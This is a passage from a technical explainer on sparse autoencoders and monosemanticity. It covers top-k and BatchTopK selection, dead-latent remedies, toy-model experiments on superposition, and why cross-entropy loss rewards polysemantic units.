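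For the backward step, suppose the slopes of the loss with respect to the four outputs are (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.5), where a negative slope means a larger output would lower the loss. Selection passes on the slopes of the selected units and replaces the others with zero, which gives (−0.3, 0, 0.1, 0). If training could adjust the activations directly with a step size of 0.1, they would become (0.93, 0.2, 0.69, 0.6), leaving the fourth unit unchanged even though it had the steepest slope.

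The zero gradient is correct because raising the fourth activation from 0.6 to 0.61 would leave the output unchanged. The output changes only when the fourth activation overtakes the third, and then it jumps. If the third is at 0.7, its output drops from 0.7 to 0 while the fourth's rises from 0 to just over 0.7. The gradient does not reflect that jump. An unselected unit's incoming weights therefore receive no gradient from this input, and neither do its outgoing weights, because they were multiplied by zero.

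A ReLU unit's output depends only on its own pre-activation, but a top-k unit's output also depends on the other units. For example, a value of 0.6 survives in the vector (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) because it is the largest, but it would be set to zero if k other values were larger. A top-k unit that outputs zero may therefore still respond to something in the input, but less strongly than k other units do.

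### The k-sparse autoencoder

Makhzani and Frey used this operation to learn features from images in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). They objected to the KL penalty on mean activations because it makes each unit active on few inputs but doesn't guarantee that few units are active on each input. Their autoencoder computes $z = W^\top x + b$, keeps the k largest entries of *z*, and reconstructs the input as $Wz + b'$. The selection is the only nonlinear step. On the MNIST handwritten digits, k = 100 produced small local fragments and k = 40 produced longer pen strokes. With k = 10, each feature covered so much of a digit that the features no longer divided it into parts, so a smaller k does not always give better units.

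They also worked out a condition under which selection picks the right units. Suppose an input is a sum of k of the network's directions, each of length 1, with strengths running from $z_1$ (the largest) down to $z_k$. Let μ be the largest overlap, or inner product, between any two directions. Overlap can lower the response of a unit whose feature is present by at most $k\mu z_1$, and can raise the response of any other unit to at most the same amount. The k largest responses therefore belong to the right units if

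$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

For two features with strengths 1 and 0.8, the directions can overlap by up to 0.2. For 64 equally strong features, the limit is 1/128, or about 0.008. Staying within the limit is sufficient for selection to work, but it is a worst-case bound, so selection may still work when directions overlap more. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has learned directions with little overlap, although Makhzani and Frey infer that it does.

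### Comparison with an L1 penalty

A soft threshold with λ = 0.2 turns the four activations above into (0.7, 0, 0.5, 0.4), which leaves three active units. To leave only two, we must raise λ to 0.6, which gives (0.3, 0, 0.1, 0). Top-k selection with k = 2 gives (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0), so it controls L0 exactly and does not shrink the activations it keeps. If a ReLU comes before the selection, k is a maximum, since fewer than k activations may be positive.

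This also makes autoencoders easier to compare, because researchers can train two of them at the same L0 without searching for the values of λ that produce it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI, found that top-k autoencoders reconstructed activations better than L1 autoencoders at equal L0, and that the gap grew with the number of latents. Refitting the active latents to undo shrinkage closed only part of the gap, so shrinkage was not the L1 penalty's only disadvantage.

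Top-k selection also removes the scale loophole, since there is no penalty to reduce by shrinking activations and lengthening the outgoing vectors. Fixing the length of those vectors is therefore optional, but OpenAI's researchers still did it because it slightly improved reconstruction.

Top-k selection can push features to align with single units, but it does so through the task loss rather than an added penalty. Suppose a feature's direction is (0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3), which has almost the same length as the aligned direction (1, 0, 0, 0). With k = 2, selection cuts the first to (0.7, 0.5, 0, 0), removing about a quarter of its squared length, but leaves the aligned version unchanged, so the task loss favours alignment. With k = 4, both versions pass through unchanged and selection no longer favours either, whereas an L1 penalty would still favour the aligned version. Top-k selection therefore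 encourages alignment only when the active features would otherwise use more than k units.

Top-k selection has no λ to tune, but researchers still have to choose k. *A is for Absorption* (2024) notes that a very small autoencoder does not learn the correct features if k is too large for its size. An autoencoder can also overfit to the k used in training. As OpenAI's researchers increased the number of latents kept at test time beyond k, reconstruction improved slightly and then became much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with 4k latents and given one eighth of the weight of the first, fixed this but made performance at k itself slightly worse.

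The main drawback is that every input gets the same k. With k = 32, an input that contains only one feature still activates 31 other units, while an input that contains a hundred loses 68 features. The extra units are whichever rank next, even if they respond only weakly through interference. OpenAI's researchers listed this among the limitations of their method and would have preferred to fix the average number of active units (L0) across inputs.

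### Selection across a batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposed a simple fix, which is to keep the *n* × *k* largest activations across each training batch of *n* inputs, regardless of which inputs they come from. The older *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) uses a third rule, under which each unit keeps a fixed percentage of its own activations across the batch, starting with the largest. The table applies all three rules to a batch of two inputs, and each rule keeps four activations.

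| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Top-k: the two largest on each input | 0.9, 0, 0.7, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0.3, 0 |
| Winner-take-all: the larger of each unit's two activations | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK: the four largest in the batch | 0.9, 0, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

Winner-take-all selection limits how often each unit is active, not how many units are active on an input, so input A keeps all its activations here. The advantage is that any unit with a positive activation somewhere in the batch receives some gradient, which makes units less likely to die. But the limit is the same for every unit, so at 5 per cent, a unit for "text in English" would train only on the 5 per cent of inputs that activate it most. The 2014 method removes the limit after training and uses all the ReLU activations.

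BatchTopK keeps the 0.6 on input A and drops the 0.3 on input B. In effect, ordinary top-k selection sets a separate threshold for each input (between 0.6 and 0.7 for A, and between 0.2 and 0.3 for B), whereas BatchTopK sets one threshold for the whole batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes this difference in terms of penalties, with top-k selection corresponding to a separate λ for each input and BatchTopK to a single λ shared by all inputs. In this respect BatchTopK is closer to an L1 penalty, but it does not shrink the activations it keeps.

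During training, the latents that survive on one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection with a fixed threshold. They estimate it by averaging the smallest surviving activation, which is 0.6 in the table's batch, over many batches. The number of active latents can then vary freely, though its average should stay close to k. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses batch selection in training and a threshold afterwards.

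In tests on GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ordinary top-k autoencoders with the same average of 32 active latents per token. One autoencoder used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens that used the fewest were mostly the markers at the start of each text, which carry little information. Results against JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, were mixed. On Gemma, BatchTopK always reconstructed activations better, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, but they expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as top-k latents because the designs are similar. That is plausible, but it is still unclear whether letting the number of active latents vary by token makes them more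 monosemantic.

### Why some units never learn

A unit that ranks just below the cut-off on every input receives no gradient, so it doesn't change while the selected units keep improving. Makhzani and Frey observed this when they trained an autoencoder on MNIST with k = 15. In the first few passes through the data, it assigned individual units to groups of similar images, much as a clustering algorithm would. Later passes kept selecting and strengthening the same units, and the others never adjusted. In a sparse autoencoder, the input vectors come from a finished model and don't change, so an unselected latent can become active only if the others weaken. OpenAI's researchers found that, without measures to prevent this, up to 90 per cent of latents were dead. Inside a language model, the earlier layers are still learning and may raise an unselected unit's activation.

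Makhzani and Frey's 2013 remedy was to start with a larger k, so that every unit had a good chance of being selected early on. They lowered k steadily from 100 to 15 over the first half of training, then kept it at 15.

Takahashi and colleagues instead keep k fixed and fade out the unselected activations:

$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1 - \alpha)\,\big(f(x) \odot \text{mask}\big)$$

The mask is 1 for the k selected units and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and α falls from 1 to 0. For a selected unit, the two terms add up to $f(x)$ for any α, while for an unselected unit only $\alpha f(x)$ remains. At α = 0.5, the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6) become (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3), and the unselected units receive half of their usual gradient. The layer therefore becomes sparse only when α reaches 0, after 4,000 of the 20,000 training steps in these models.

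Takahashi and colleagues used this annealing to make training more stable. They write that it greatly improved convergence, but their published comparisons vary k, the width of the model and the number of dense layers, not the annealing. Units can also start dying once α is 0. However, a gradual start is safer with top-k than with an L1 penalty, because a top-k layer ends with at most k active units under any schedule, whereas Cetin and colleagues got much less sparsity when they delayed the penalty.

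*Auxiliary losses* train the dead units directly. The version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, called AuxK, marks a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for about 10 million tokens. Let *e* be the part of the input that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. On each input, the method takes the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them alone to produce a reconstruction $\hat e$ of that error. The full loss is

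$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$$

For example, if the autoencoder reconstructs (1, 0.3) as (1, 0), the dead latents have to produce (0, 0.3), and the gradient turns them towards what the live latents miss. Training them this way adds about 10 per cent to the computation. The researchers also started each latent with incoming weights that point in the same direction as its outgoing weights. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, only 7 per cent were dead.

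Later designs modify the auxiliary loss. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats the error as a fixed target, so the extra term cannot change the live units through it. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that AuxK reaches only units that are already dead, and adds a similar loss for underused ones. None of these losses requires a revived unit to represent one concept. The error on an input may contain several missing features at once, and a unit that learns to supply their sum still lowers the loss.

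*Resampling* is a cruder method that gives dead units new weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories and, every 1,000 steps, randomly reset any neuron active on fewer than one token in 200,000. This rule would reset even a perfect detector for anything rarer than that. With 8 neurons active at a time, resampling still left 3.5 per cent of neurons dead in layers of 8,192 and 22.9 per cent in layers twice as wide. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) resamples more cautiously, replacing at most 2 per cent of latents in each round.

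### Where selection takes place

In a transformer, the most common place for top-k selection is inside the MLP layer, directly after the ReLU:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) applied top-k selection to the MLP layers of T5, a language model, and ViT, an image model, to save computation. They found that k = 64 was enough to nearly match the ordinary T5, and k = 256 the ordinary ViT. Few neurons were active in these models even without a sparsity constraint. In the base version of T5, an average of only 2.7 per cent of the 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer were active, or about 83. In ViT the figure was 6.3 per cent, or about 194, so a limit of 256 would leave many inputs untouched. Korznikov and colleagues apply top-k selection in the same place to make neurons interpretable, with a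 far stricter limit of 8 active neurons out of 8,192.

Takahashi and colleagues apply the selection to the output of a whole layer, which is the residual stream, so a "unit" in their models is one coordinate of that stream, not an MLP neuron. The residual stream normally has no privileged basis, but selection creates one because rotating a vector changes which of its entries are largest. In their models, selection also lets only 64 non-zero numbers per token pass from one layer to the next, except at the last two layers, which remain dense to preserve performance.

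An MLP neuron belongs to a single layer. It has one set of incoming weights, which determines when it is active, and one outgoing vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The attention and MLP parts of every layer can write to a coordinate of the residual stream, so it has no single set of incoming weights, and later layers can read it. Takahashi and colleagues can therefore follow one coordinate through the whole depth of a model, such as one that responds to the word "work" in nearly every layer. Selection inside the MLP leaves the residual stream dense, so the stream could still hold many features in superposition even if every active neuron stood for one concept.

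## Do sparsity penalties produce single-concept units when the true features are known?

When a unit in a real model responds to two things, it is hard to know whether it mixes two features or represents one that nobody has thought of. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter knows all the features and can count the monosemantic units. If sparsity penalties failed in toy models, we would have little reason to expect them to work in language models. Success in toy models is weaker evidence about language models, because the experimenter also chooses how rare the features are and how many units the network has, and both affect the result.

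### Removing superposition by dropping features

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, each input *x* is a list of feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses *x* into a smaller number of hidden activations, $h = Wx$, and approximates *x* as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The loss is the squared error weighted by feature importance. With 20 features and five hidden units, the network represents only the five most important features when features are common. As features become rarer, it represents more of them in superposition.

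Elhage and colleagues write that an L1 penalty on *h* easily removes superposition from these models but raises the loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below some threshold of importance, especially those that do not line up with single units. They mention this in a short discussion of strategy and give no figures for the loss or the number of features eliminated.

A simplified calculation shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose a feature of importance *I* has a hidden unit to itself, with weight *w* into the unit and the same weight out of it, and ignore the bias. At strength *x* the activation is *wx* and the output is *w*²*x*. Averaged over the inputs that contain the feature, the cost is

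$$\frac{I(1-w^2)^2}{3} + \frac{\lambda w}{2}$$

Dropping the feature (*w* = 0) gives a loss of *I*/3. A positive *w* can give a lower loss only if *I* is more than about 1.4λ, so with λ = 0.1 the network would drop any feature with importance below 0.14. Spreading the feature's direction equally over four units would double the penalty, as before, which would raise the threshold to 0.28. The network would therefore keep a feature of importance 0.2 if it had its own unit, but drop it if it were spread over four. The feature's frequency doesn't affect these thresholds because it multiplies both terms.

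So the penalty can remove superposition by making the network represent fewer things. Elhage and colleagues expect this to substantially hurt the performance of language models, which seem to contain information about a great many very rare things, such as people who come up less than once in a million tokens. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) calculated how much less a similar toy model can reduce its loss without superposition, though they did not study an L1 penalty. Their model has *d* hidden units and raises each output to an odd power *m*, and each feature is present with probability *p*. The network can reduce the loss by an amount of order *pd* without superposition, and of order $pd^m$ with it if features are rare enough. For *d* = 10 and *m* = 3 that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constant factors,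 but it requires more than a thousand features, each present on at most about one input in a thousand.

A weak penalty should raise the loss much less than a strong one. At a minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to the amount of superposition is zero, so a small reduction in superposition barely changes the loss. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect that L1 regularisation could remove a little superposition from real models with almost no increase in loss. This argument does not establish how much superposition could be removed this way.

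### Equal losses, different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues ran a more detailed test with 512 features, each present in one of every 64 inputs, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 feature strengths into 64 numbers, which were the network's input. The network had one hidden ReLU layer, usually with 1,024 neurons, followed by a linear output layer. Because the compression happens before the network, the features are always in superposition in the input, and the experiment tests whether the hidden layer separates them. This design also lets the hidden layer have more neurons than there are features.

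They trained networks on three tasks. The *feature decoder* has to output the original 512 strengths. The *re-projector* has to output a different random compression of the same features. In the *absolute-value* task, the input is a compressed version of the differences between two lists of strengths, and the network has to output the absolute value of each difference. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if r, its strongest response as a share of the total, exceeded 0.999.

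On the decoder task, networks trained without a sparsity penalty reached practically the same loss at different learning rates, though one caption describes the loss as slightly lower at higher rates. The networks ranged from mostly polysemantic at low rates to mostly monosemantic at high rates. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what these neurons were doing.

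The task loss therefore does not determine whether units are monosemantic, even with two neurons for every feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that random starting weights can leave several features on one neuron even when each could have had its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that the two kinds of solution lie in separate basins, so that training cannot move from one to the other without raising the loss. If a path of equal loss connected them, the number of monosemantic neurons would probably keep drifting after the loss levelled off. The number did keep rising in networks trained on features of unequal frequency, but Jermyn and colleagues suspect that those networks were still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss.

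### Why negative biases help

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A rough calculation suggests why. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about ±1/√64, or ±0.125. A neuron whose incoming weights match one feature's direction therefore responds to that feature with 1 and to each of the other 511 with about ±0.125. If its bias is zero, the small positive responses add up to about 25, so r is only 0.04. With a bias of −0.4, the main response falls to 0.6 and the others usually all fall to zero, so r is 1.

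The measurements fit this explanation. In one trained network, monosemantic neurons stayed inactive until their feature's strength reached about 0.4. In a network trained on features a quarter as common, where interference is weaker, they became active at about 0.3. Weak signals are more likely to come from interference than from the feature itself, so the network performs better when its neurons don't respond to them.

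Because r is measured with one feature present at a time, it does not capture the combined interference from several features. When eight other features are present, their overlaps add up to a typical interference of about 0.2, and the total would exceed 0.4 on roughly 2 per cent of inputs, whereas any one feature is present on only 1.6 per cent. A neuron could therefore pass the test and still activate on many inputs that do not contain its feature, although most of those activations would be weak.

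Jermyn and colleagues used the observation about biases to steer training. They shifted all the biases by −1 at the start, which kept every neuron inactive. Training would stall without a gradient, so they applied weight decay to the biases alone, slowly moving them towards zero until neurons began to activate and learn. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the task loss alone.

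This plausibly works because a neuron with a strongly negative bias at first activates only on the few inputs that push it hardest, and learns only from those. The method changes which minimum training finds without changing the minima themselves. On the decoder task, it gave highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate, with losses comparable to ordinary training. The exact starting bias mattered little as long as it was below about −√ε, where ε is the frequency of each feature (−0.125 when ε is 1/64). In that range, 30 to 50 per cent of neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. The number fell quickly at higher starting biases.

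The re-projector gave similar results. On the absolute-value task, however, several networks stayed largely polysemantic despite a negative starting bias, and they also needed a higher learning rate or slower decay. Jermyn and colleagues think this task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases pass through the useful range before the network can find a monosemantic solution. The more monosemantic networks also had lower losses on this task.

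The method also worked with GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but was more sensitive to the starting bias, which had to be close to −1.

### The comparison with an L1 penalty

Jermyn and colleagues compared their method, which uses negative starting biases and no penalty, with L1 penalties of several strengths on the decoder task. Intermediate penalties produced highly monosemantic networks, while stronger ones harmed the task and weaker ones left many polysemantic neurons. The best of the L1 networks was about as monosemantic as the negative-bias network. Their task losses are described as comparable in the text, but the negative-bias network's loss is lower according to a caption. A small difference in that direction would not be surprising, because an L1 penalty also causes shrinkage.

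This is the most direct evidence that an L1 penalty can produce single-concept units inside a network, but it comes from a single comparison on one synthetic task. The paper's text also gives the L1 networks' average initial bias as zero, while its list of training settings gives −1 for the same runs. If the list is right, the result may be partly due to the negative initial bias rather than the penalty alone.

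If the text is right, the comparison shows that a penalty can produce single-concept neurons but is not needed to do so. Sparsity itself may still be necessary, since a neuron with a negative bias is also inactive on most inputs. Jermyn and colleagues regard the two methods as compatible. An L1 penalty changes the loss to favor solutions with sparse activations, and a negative starting bias makes training more likely to find such a solution where one already exists.

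### What the remaining polysemantic neurons do

Even the most monosemantic decoder networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons. The number of neurons with positive biases was 33 with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. Jermyn and colleagues could explain why this number is close to the input dimension, but not why it is always slightly higher.

This happens because these neurons together compute something close to a linear function. Their positive biases keep them mostly in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and their outgoing weights make the biases nearly cancel in the output. The output is then an approximate copy of the feature list, limited to the 64 dimensions that remain after compression. The linear map's singular values, which measure how much it stretches each independent direction, are all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. A perfect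 projection of 512 features onto 64 dimensions would return, on average, 64/512 or 0.125 of each feature's strength. This agrees with the measurements, in which the group added between 0.09 and 0.16 of the strength for most features.

Such a small contribution is useful because the monosemantic neurons do not respond to weak signals at all. A weak signal is probably interference, but it might be real, so the best guess is slightly above zero. The polysemantic group supplies that correction for all the features at once, and more than about 64 neurons would add nothing, because the input has only 64 dimensions. This fully explains why some neurons are polysemantic in this case, and a shortage of neurons has little to do with it. An L1 penalty would penalize these neurons heavily because they are active on most inputs, but Jermyn and colleagues examined them only in networks trained with negative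 starting biases.

When a feature had two monosemantic neurons, the second allowed a more flexible response to that feature. A single ReLU neuron's response has one bend, which the network uses to cut off weak signals. A second neuron adds another bend, so the output can stay at zero for weak signals, rise steeply when the feature's presence is uncertain, and then follow the feature's true strength closely once the feature is almost certainly present. Several neurons can therefore represent the same concept even when each represents only that concept.

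### Enough neurons and rare enough features

The number of monosemantic neurons rose as the hidden layer widened, even beyond 512 neurons (one per feature), where the loss levelled off. The proportion of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at 512, perhaps because the largest networks needed more training.

Width also determined whether monosemanticity cost anything. The table compares networks that started with negative biases to those that started with biases around zero.

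| Hidden neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with negative starting biases |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

With negative starting biases, a large fraction of neurons became monosemantic even when there were fewer neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues write that this did not increase the loss, but their comparison shows slightly higher loss at 256 and 384 neurons. They tentatively suggest that polysemanticity is how a network compensates for having too few neurons for its task.

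Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset the computation added by extra neurons by giving the network only a fixed random subset of the possible connections. But even modest weight sparsity raised the loss so much that dense networks did better for the same amount of computation.

The features also have to be rare. Monosemanticity began to fall gradually once an average input contained more than about 16 features, a quarter of the 64 input dimensions, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left at about 128. *Compressed sensing*, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, may explain the decline. Exact recovery needs a number of measurements roughly proportional to the number of active features, so when too many are active the network can only approximate them, and it learns a different algorithm for doing so. Very rare features were also a problem, because they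 appeared so seldom that the biases had mostly decayed before the network learned them. Slower decay and longer training helped.

A language model may well meet the condition that few features are present at once. The condition that there are more neurons than features is much harder to meet if language models rely on superposition. The toy result might still carry over if a layer had enough neurons for the most important features, but we cannot tell from these experiments whether that is realistic.

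### Later work on related questions

Nobody seems to have repeated the L1 comparison directly, but later studies have extended parts of it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) come closest to the bias method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They adjust the biases of a sparse autoencoder during training to control how often each latent activates. They prove that the algorithm recovers all the true features if the data are sparse, non-negative mixtures of those features and meet certain other conditions. The proof applies to the autoencoder's latents, not the model's own neurons. A more practical version of the algorithm worked on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Jermyn and colleagues had also tried adjusting biases according to how often each neuron activates, and found it no better than simple decay.

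The task loss can matter too. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. Raising the error to the fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, including those from dropping a feature. With this loss, the network represented each feature with five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

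Structure in the data can also lead neurons to specialise. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained ordinary networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on data from 25 separate clusters, without telling the networks which cluster an input came from. With ReLU, about 16 per cent of the active neurons had weights aligned with a single cluster. About two thirds of those, or roughly one active neuron in ten, also got more than half of their activation energy (the mean squared activation) from that cluster. With ReGLU, in which one part of a neuron gates another, about four in ten active neurons met both conditions. The one-half threshold is much looser than Jermyn and colleagues' 99.9 per cent, and clusters are easier to separate than features because each input belongs to only one cluster.

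Neuroscientists have studied a similar question in models of the brain, where firing rates cannot be negative and activity uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) presents theory and experiments in which these two constraints make single neurons selective for single factors. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this in a linear autoencoder, which *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) summarises as requiring a sufficiently "square" input distribution.

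An example with an L1 penalty shows what squareness means. Suppose two quantities, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each range from −1 to 1 and average zero, and two neurons have to represent them without going negative. If each neuron represents one quantity, the activations can be $s_1 + 1$ and $s_2 + 1$, with an average total of 2. If the neurons mix the quantities, the activations can be $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$, each plus whatever constant keeps it from going negative. When every combination of values occurs, so that the data fill a square, that constant is 1.41 and the average total is 2.83, so the penalty favours separate neurons. But if the two quantities are never extreme together, so that $|s_1| + |s_2|$ is at most 1, a constant of 0.71 is enough. The average total for the mixed neurons is then 1.41, which is below 2, so the same penalty favours neurons that respond to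 both quantities.

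## Why can a sparsely active unit still respond to several concepts?

An L1 penalty can favour mixed neurons when two quantities are never extreme at the same time. A more basic problem is that both the penalty and top-k selection treat each input separately, while monosemanticity depends on what the different inputs that activate a unit have in common.

Suppose that Korean text and HTTP requests each produce an activation of 1. They can have separate units or share one.

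| Input | Separate units | Shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text only | (1, 0): total 1, one active | (1, 0): total 1, one active |
| HTTP request only | (0, 1): total 1, one active | (1, 0): total 1, one active |
| Both | (1, 1): total 2, two active | (2, 0): total 2, one active |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row whether the two concepts share a unit or have separate units. The number of active units is also the same unless both concepts are present, in which case sharing uses one fewer of the k places. If the concepts never occur together, only the task loss can discourage sharing, because a shared unit sends the next layer the same signal for either concept.

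A unit shared by two concepts is active more often than a unit for just one of them. If each concept occurs on 1 per cent of inputs, the shared unit is active on 2 per cent. Limits on how often each unit is active, such as the KL penalty or winner-take-all selection, would affect the shared unit differently as a result, but they would affect a unit for one concept that occurs on 2 per cent of inputs in the same way.

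A sparsely active unit can also respond to several concepts because those concepts often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that such co-occurrence leads to polysemantic latents in sparse autoencoders, because the autoencoder has to reconstruct well with few active latents. The theory depends on how often two concepts are present together, which is not the same as their correlation. Two independent concepts that each occur on half of all inputs are uncorrelated, yet both are present on a quarter of inputs. Two concepts that each occur once in a thousand inputs, always together, are perfectly correlated but rarely present. The pressure for few active latents can also distort what a latent means through feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays off where a more specific latent is active.

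### Why cross-entropy rewards sharing

Before they turned to sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition by making their activations sparse. They went as far as "1-hot" activations, with only one neuron active at a time. Brian Chen, who ran the experiments, produced models whose neurons typically activated alone. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The group had expected that monosemantic models would be possible but would perform much worse. It concluded instead that the approach was "fundamentally non-viable".

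The paper describes these experiments in a few sentences, without saying how many neurons were polysemantic or what criteria it used to judge them. The accompanying argument is easier to assess. It uses one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, which never occur together and each determine the next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly but otherwise has to divide its probability among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is lower even though the neuron is polysemantic.

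A neuron can reduce the loss more by responding to two concepts than to one, because its state carries more information when it is on half of the time than when it is on a quarter of the time. Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats. In this set-up, the neuron reduces the loss by the entropy of its on/off state, which is 0.56 nats if it is on a quarter of the time and 0.69 if it is on half of the time. The same holds for rarer concepts. A neuron that is on for 1 per cent of inputs reduces the loss by 0.056 nats, and adding a second, equally common concept increases the reduction to 0.098.

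The case for sharing a unit can be much stronger in a large model. Suppose there is one spare unit and two equally common contexts, each of which determines a different next token. Without the unit, the model gives each token a background probability of 0.001 in its context. If the unit responds to both contexts, the model gives each token a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If the unit responds only to the first, the loss is zero there and −ln 0.001, or 6.91, in the second, for an average of 3.45. Sharing gives a lower average loss whenever the background probability is below one quarter. The gap is large here because cross-entropy is much higher when the correct token has a probability near zero than when it has a probability of one half.

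The argument extends to layers with many units. Suppose a layer has five units, at most one of them active at a time, and there are ten equally common contexts. If each unit responds to only one context, the other five contexts activate no unit, and the loss is ½ ln 5, or 0.80. If four units respond to two contexts each and the fifth responds to one, only one context activates no unit, and the loss falls to 0.55.

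Sharing units becomes even more useful when two can be active at once. There are ten ways to choose two units out of five, so each of the ten contexts can have its own pair. If each unit raises the scores of all four tokens whose contexts use it, the correct token gets at least twice the boost of any other, and the loss can be practically zero. Every unit then responds to four unrelated contexts, even though only two units are active at a time. This is superposition, because ten directions are represented in five dimensions. A sparsity constraint that allows more than one active unit therefore doesn't rule out superposition either.

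All these examples have fewer units than contexts, which seems realistic for language. With a unit for each context, dedicated units would do at least as well as shared ones. Sparsity might also leave in place sources of polysemantic units other than sharing. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists features at right angles that do not line up with neurons, features that the network represents non-linearly, and representations that build up a combined meaning without separate features for its parts. An L1 penalty acts on the first by encouraging alignment with neurons, but it does not obviously help with the other two.

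### What changes with squared error

Bricken and colleagues limit their conclusion to models trained with cross-entropy. They write that with squared error, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may have the same loss, and the monosemantic one may even be better if some features matter more than others. To see this, we return to the spare unit and measure the squared difference between the predicted probabilities of the two tokens and the correct values of 0 and 1. For simplicity, we treat the background probability as zero here.

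| Loss | How common the two contexts are | Shared unit | Unit for the more common context (either, if equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 3.45 |
| Cross-entropy | 70% and 30% | 0.61 | 2.07 |
| Squared error | 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Squared error | 70% and 30% | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Missing a context completely adds at most 1 to the loss under squared error, so ignoring that context can be worthwhile. Under cross-entropy it adds 6.91, and sharing a unit is better in both cases.

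This helps explain why sparsity could work in toy models and fail in language models. Jermyn and colleagues found monosemantic and polysemantic networks with almost the same loss. Bricken and colleagues report that later work on more realistic tasks suggested this equality was specific to the original task. Sparse autoencoders train with squared error, so the cross-entropy argument does not apply to their latents.

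Features can still share dimensions under squared error, however. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a toy model with a quadratic loss and independent features that average zero. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions at the optimum if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a quantity divided by the square of its average square, and it is high for quantities that are usually zero. For example, a feature that is present with probability *p*, taking the values +1 and −1 equally often, and is otherwise zero has a kurtosis of 1/*p*. This is above 3 if the feature is present on fewer than a third of inputs, as most features of language presumably are.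 The threshold may be different in other models.

### Incidental polysemanticity

In the cross-entropy argument, units share concepts because there are too few units. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, explains how units can share concepts even when there are plenty of units. This is the incidental polysemanticity mentioned earlier, called incidental because a network could reach an equally low loss without it.

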